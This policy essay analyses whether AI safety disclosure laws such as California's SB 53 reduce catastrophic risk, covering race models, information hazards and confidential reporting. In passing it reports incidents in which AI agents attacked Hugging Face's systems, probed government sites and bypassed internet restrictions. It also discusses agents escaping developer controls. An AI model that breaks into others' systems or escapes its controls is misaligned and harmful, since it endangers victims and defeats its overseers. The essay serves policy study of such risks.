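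The effect of disclosure also depends on whether users are willing and able to choose safer products. A car buyer can protect herself by choosing a car that is less likely to roll over, but a person who switches to a more careful AI developer gets almost no protection, because a weapon made with another developer's model could still kill her. Few users would accept a worse product for such a small benefit, and many use whichever model their employer has bought.

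The last condition is that it must be acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. Fung and his coauthors give leaded gasoline as a case where it wasn't. Congress banned lead instead of requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because children would have breathed the fumes from other people's cars. Catastrophic AI risk is similar, so by this standard a minimum safety requirement suits it better than disclosure alone.

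But the brief is mostly about users' choices, and AI disclosures have other readers. A regulator can open an investigation, a journalist can notice a missing document, and an employee can object or resign. Insurers could charge careless developers more, as they do in nuclear power, but only if they cover the risk, and they have no reason to study a risk they exclude. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

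Having more readers changes which improvement matters most. In the invented example, a single reader had a 24% chance of understanding a published warning and getting the fault fixed. If five readers each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. With the chance of publication still at 50%, disclosure would avert 37% of cases instead of 12%. Adding 20 points to the chance of publication would then raise the figure to 52%, a larger gain than 20 points would bring at either of the other steps. A publication law is therefore most valuable where several capable readers are ready to act. This calculation assumes that the readers are independent, which five journalists relying on the same press release would not be.

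### A pause pledge dropped in public

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 shows that a company can publicly weaken a commitment. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same rewrite committed Anthropic to more disclosure, in the form of safety roadmaps and risk reports.

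Anthropic dropped the pledge even though it was public. Nobody knows what the company would have done without disclosure, so the case does not show that disclosure has no effect on conduct. A company that could change its policy in secret might have dropped the pledge earlier. Because the policy was public, critics could also compare the versions, and Anthropic had to explain the change.

The disclosure law, SB 53, may even have encouraged Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. The law had been in force for less than two months and had made frameworks legally binding, so keeping a written pledge became riskier. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason, and said openly that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges. The timing fits both explanations, and the available evidence isn't enough to distinguish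 them.

### The pauses of summer 2026

A few months later, developers did pause some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had halted part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, though no pledge required it to do so.

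These pauses followed incidents that had become public, but the incidents could have caused the pauses without the publicity. OpenAI might have stopped training as soon as it learned what its agents had done, even if nobody else had found out. Showing that disclosure mattered would require knowing what the company would have done in that case.

OpenAI's earlier behavior is weak evidence that disclosure changes conduct. When its staff noticed warning signs in May, June and early July, no outsider knew, and testing continued or soon resumed. Once the attack on Hugging Face was public, the company paused training. However, a break-in at another company is much more serious than an unexplained message board, so OpenAI might have reacted more strongly even if the break-in had stayed private. It also had another reason for caution, because on August 7, before it announced the pause, it said it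 couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached its highest level of cyber risk.

The cause of a broader pause in September is just as uncertain. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connected it to incidents from the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to a new incident on September 20, after which the company stopped the affected training run. If OpenAI stopped that run before telling anyone about the incident, publicity can't have been the reason, although the company may have expected to have to explain itself later.

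Anthropic's review of its old test logs, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, is better evidence. Anthropic had no part in the attack and could respond only because it learned of it, so disclosure almost certainly changed its conduct. But SB 53 didn't require the announcements that prompted the review, so the case supports warning other developers promptly more than it supports the law as written.

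Researchers would struggle to repeat the mining study with AI developers, because Christensen and his coauthors had 151 covered companies and only a handful of companies train frontier models. If AI agents escaped their developers' controls 80 times a year, and a new law cut that by 13%, as in mining, the count would fall to about 70. But if escapes happened independently and at random, a yearly count of around 80 would typically vary by about nine, so researchers couldn't detect the improvement from one year's figures. A law that made developers search harder might also raise the number of known escapes while reducing the true number.

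Records of how companies made their decisions may be more useful than counts. If California obtains OpenAI's internal messages from July and August through its lawsuit, the messages could show whether managers decided to pause before or after they began discussing how the public would react.

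## When disclosure could increase risk

Some critics fear that disclosure laws could make a catastrophe more likely. Developers who can see each other's progress might race harder, and attackers might learn from published tests. Such laws could also discourage developers from looking for faults, or convince the public that someone has dealt with the danger.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

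*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of the argument about racing. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability (how good it is at building AI) and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is equally disastrous for everyone.

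Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 0.5, it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.5. That would give the second team almost a 50% chance of success, worth almost 0.5 to it. Staying behind would be worth only 0.3, because it would have a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. To remove the second team's reason to overtake, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where both options are worth 0.1 to the second team. The leader then wins, but with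 an 80% chance of disaster.

If the lead were 0.4 instead, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win, so the chance of disaster would be 20%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more would take every precaution.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win, so it can take precautions. A weak team takes more risks, but it wins only if its rival is weak too. If capabilities are spread evenly, the chance that both teams are in the bottom tenth of the range is 1%. Public information is dangerous when the teams are close in capability, and the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%.

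The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A team can gain at most one point by cutting precautions, so a wider range of capabilities makes skill more important than recklessness.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster if teams know only their own capability | Chance of disaster if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 19% | 23% |
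| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 56% | 42% |

Public information is more dangerous in the first two cases but safer in the third. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which arises when enmity is low and skill matters less. In all three cases, the chance of disaster would be zero if no team knew even its own capabilities, but a company can hardly avoid learning how good its models are.

### When luck also matters

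*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the same choices and payoffs, with two states as the competitors, but the state with the higher score is now only more likely to win, not certain to. If its score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives it a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 99% when *m* is 50.

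Revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that are close to cut their precautions. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting precautions, so the first effect is stronger and public information is safer. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the more dangerous option only when *m*, which rises as luck matters less, exceeds 6. At that point, a state with an average lead in capability would win about 95% of the time if both sides took equal precautions.

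As *m* grows without limit, this model produces the same rule as the earlier one, in which safety equals the lead divided by the enmity. The two papers' results therefore differ mainly because of the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

Emery-Xu and his coauthors illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented some of that buildup. But when the Soviet Union demonstrated a small lead by launching the Sputnik satellite, the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and his coauthors chose them to fit it.

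### Whether AI developers are in such a race

A small lead in AI doesn't yet seem decisive. Several companies sell frontier models at the same time, and the best open-weight models follow a few months behind. This could change if AI took over most AI research, because the first developer to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. Emery-Xu and his coauthors also expect races to become more decisive in their final stages. Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish the scores of their best internal models would take effect at about that time, when publication is most dangerous according to these models of AI races. He answers that companies will race whether or not they publish.

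In both models, competitors choose their precautions once and can't make agreements. Real companies could agree to slow down, but each would want to know that the others were keeping their word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is a good argument for letting developers see each other's progress, or having an inspector they all trust monitor it, if they take up Amodei's call to coordinate the pace of frontier development.

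People may also react to falling behind less calmly than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a short, simplified race made more unsafe choices when behind. If developers do the same, telling a company it is far behind could make it more reckless. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own rewards, not a disaster for everyone.

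All of this concerns knowledge of capabilities, whereas disclosure laws deal largely with safety practices. A developer that explains how it detects falsified logs reveals little about how close it is to a breakthrough, and rivals can copy the method. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, does find that risk-taking can offset gains in safety, as when drivers with better brakes go faster. This is a reason to watch how developers use safer methods, but only a weak reason to keep the methods secret.

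System cards report capabilities, but rivals can test a released model themselves. The argument that disclosure could intensify racing is therefore strongest for unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its race model that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. A law could keep that delay for rivals while informing the government. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, suggests that mandatory transparency could play a critical role even if only government officials receive the information.

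### Information that helps attackers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He explains that specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and that a general idea can be too, because a skilled person may be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous, because it can help an attacker identify the most promising of many options.

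A published biological evaluation might give an attacker useful data if it includes the test questions and the model's correct answers. Even without them, it could reveal the stage of weapons work at which the model helped most, which would show an attacker where to concentrate. Anthropic's statement that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background reveals much less, mainly that the model is worth trying. Concealment also has risks because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary may take it as a sign that the hidden information is valuable.

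Whether publishing a discovery does more harm than good depends on who can use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that attackers gain little from information they would have found anyway or can't apply, so publication mostly helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. It also argues that defenders gain if publication prompts more people to look for a solution, and if an effective one exists and can reach everyone who needs it.

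Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually fix one within weeks and distribute the fix automatically. If a flaw affects a million computers and 90% of them receive the fix within a month, waiting a month before publishing the details cuts the number exposed from a million to 100,000. Defending against a new virus is much harder. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after decades of research. Detailed results from a biological evaluation may therefore help attackers for years before defenders develop a defense.

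A cyber evaluation can reveal both software flaws and the technique a model used to find them, and the two need different treatment. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw, publishing it does little harm and teaches other programmers what to avoid. But the technique may still work on other software. If the AI developer published its full instructions and tools, an attacker could use them to look for flaws there.

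Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. However, they deliberately leave out other benefits of openness, including being able to hold laboratories accountable. Their analysis also covers research papers, code and trained models, which generally help an attacker far more than a safety framework or a risk rating would.

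Withholding work may also achieve less than a developer hopes, because others may reproduce it. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. This argument is weaker today for the largest models, which few groups can afford to train, but it still applies to ideas that a small team could rediscover.

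### What redaction and confidential filing cost the public

Developers can remove dangerous details from a public report, as SB 53 allows, or send them only to the state. But the most dangerous details are often the most informative. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares open benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, with closed "red team" tests, in which experts probe a model interactively. The closed tests cost more but are more accurate, partly because the experts can use sensitive details. If companies publish only the benchmark results, the public sees the weaker evidence.

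Readers also can't tell a justified redaction from one that hides an embarrassing result, but a trusted outsider could help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lets developers provide a third party's attestation when publishing the details would be against the public interest. It also criticizes practices that security concerns can't justify. For example, some reports say a model scores "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them.

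Developers leave some tests out of their reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting proposal, asks developers how they address the risk of leaving evaluations unreported, and whether they tested earlier versions of a model without publishing the results. If a developer ran 40 biological tests and published the results of 12, even a bare list of all 40 would let readers see how much was missing without giving them anything they could use as a weapon.

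Developers can share more with confidential recipients than with the public, but each recipient is another possible source of leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that details about training data help evaluators infer what dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, but also increase security risks. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a document each year, giving it to ten of them would raise the yearly chance of at least one leak to almost 10%. It is therefore often best to share such information with a small group of experts, though they may miss things that a larger group would notice.

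Voters lose the most from confidential filing, because they have to trust that officials read the documents and act on them. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that insiders can gain power from access to secrets. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how many reports it received, how many it investigated, and, after a delay, what it found.

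### Reasons to test less

A developer that must disclose the risks it finds may prefer not to look for them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyze this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, companies learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. Under mandatory disclosure, however, customers learn more of what a company knows.

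Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault. Fixing the fault early is worth $30 million to the company, so if it can keep the result private, the test has an expected profit of $2 million. If the company must disclose the fault, and doing so would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales, the same test has an expected loss of $3 million, and a company that cares only about money would skip it.

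The incentive to test could be restored in several ways. A law could require the test, so that a company couldn't avoid bad news by staying ignorant. It could protect developers who promptly report and fix a fault, much as aviation regulators protect pilots. Or courts could make developers pay for any harm their models cause, whether or not they knew of the danger. Polinsky and Shavell find that this rule removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because the company pays either way. The rule would work less well for a catastrophe that cost more than the company could pay.

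This argument also assumes that companies would test thoroughly if they didn't have to disclose. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) argues that competition already pushes developers to keep testing short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. If every developer had to disclose how long it tested and what it left out, a careful one could at least show customers what extra testing the delay had allowed.

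Publication can discourage candor as well as testing. Bostrom cites a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's policy meetings stifled dissent and seemed to reduce the quality of debate. If an AI company had to publish its internal arguments about whether a model was safe, a worried engineer might say less. This is a strong objection to publishing transcripts, but it doesn't apply to publishing the company's conclusions. Auditors could still read the dissenting views in private.

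Developers who fear liability also have an incentive to make vague promises in binding frameworks like those under SB 53. Specific minimum requirements could solve this, but requiring longer documents won't.

### A false sense of security

A published framework might reassure people without protecting them. Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), but he was referring to the bill's focus on the largest models, not to the publication of safety plans. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

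Newsom's objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which also leaves out smaller models. SB 1047 would not have relied on publication alone, because it also required outside audits, as The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* notes.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that partial protection was better than none. thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the safeguards the bill required amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by the California State Senate. A law that covers only large models harms people threatened by small ones only if it makes someone less careful about the small models.

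Some experimental evidence supports the broader worry that disclosure itself can create false confidence. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. But Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. A disclosure duty may therefore work better for practices a developer can change, such as poor monitoring, than for its unavoidable interest in selling its models.

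There is little sign that disclosure laws have reassured the American public so far. Months after SB 53 took effect, most people in Annenberg's summer survey still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many of them had probably never heard of the law, so the survey doesn't show how people react when they know about it. Legislators and business customers are more likely to know that a framework exists and to assume that it provides protection. They are less likely to make this mistake if the framework says plainly what it doesn't protect against, as Anthropic's security documents do for attacks by the most capable states.

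### Weak rules in place of strong ones

A disclosure law could also use up the political will for a stronger rule, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn. This would increase risk only if legislators would otherwise have passed the stronger rule. California doesn't fit that pattern well, since SB 1047 had already failed when SB 53 passed, and SB 53 didn't stop state officials from proposing an emergency shutdown power after the Hugging Face attack.

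Formal models differ on whether weak safety rules can backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that weak regulation backfires in one earlier model but not in its own. It attributes the difference to the earlier model simplifying costs and leaving out competition among the businesses that use AI. Both models concern safety requirements, so they are only indirect evidence about disclosure.

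Preemption is a more direct way for a weak rule to displace a strong one, unless the federal law sets only a minimum.

### Who should receive what

Different kinds of information carry such different dangers that no single recipient is right for all of them. The table below shows a reasonable way to divide the information among recipients, although the right choice will sometimes depend on the case.

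| Information | Best recipient | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and general test methods | The public | Vague promises that reassure without protecting |
| Risk ratings and safeguards of a released model | The public | Readers trust ratings that nobody has checked |
| Detailed biological or chemical test results | Government experts and vetted evaluators, with a public summary | Attackers learn from a leak |
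| An unfixed software flaw | The software's maker first, then the public after a fix | Attackers exploit it, or the maker delays the fix |
| Capabilities of an unreleased model | A regulator and outside evaluators | Close rivals cut precautions if they find out |
| A model's intrusion into someone else's systems | The victim and the state at once, then other developers and the public | Developers stop looking for intrusions |
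| Specific weaknesses in a developer's security | Security auditors and a regulator | Thieves use them to steal the model |
| Internal disagreements about safety | Auditors and investigators | Employees stop speaking frankly |
| Model weights | Nobody outside the developer, except evaluators working on secured computers | A thief can run the model without safeguards |
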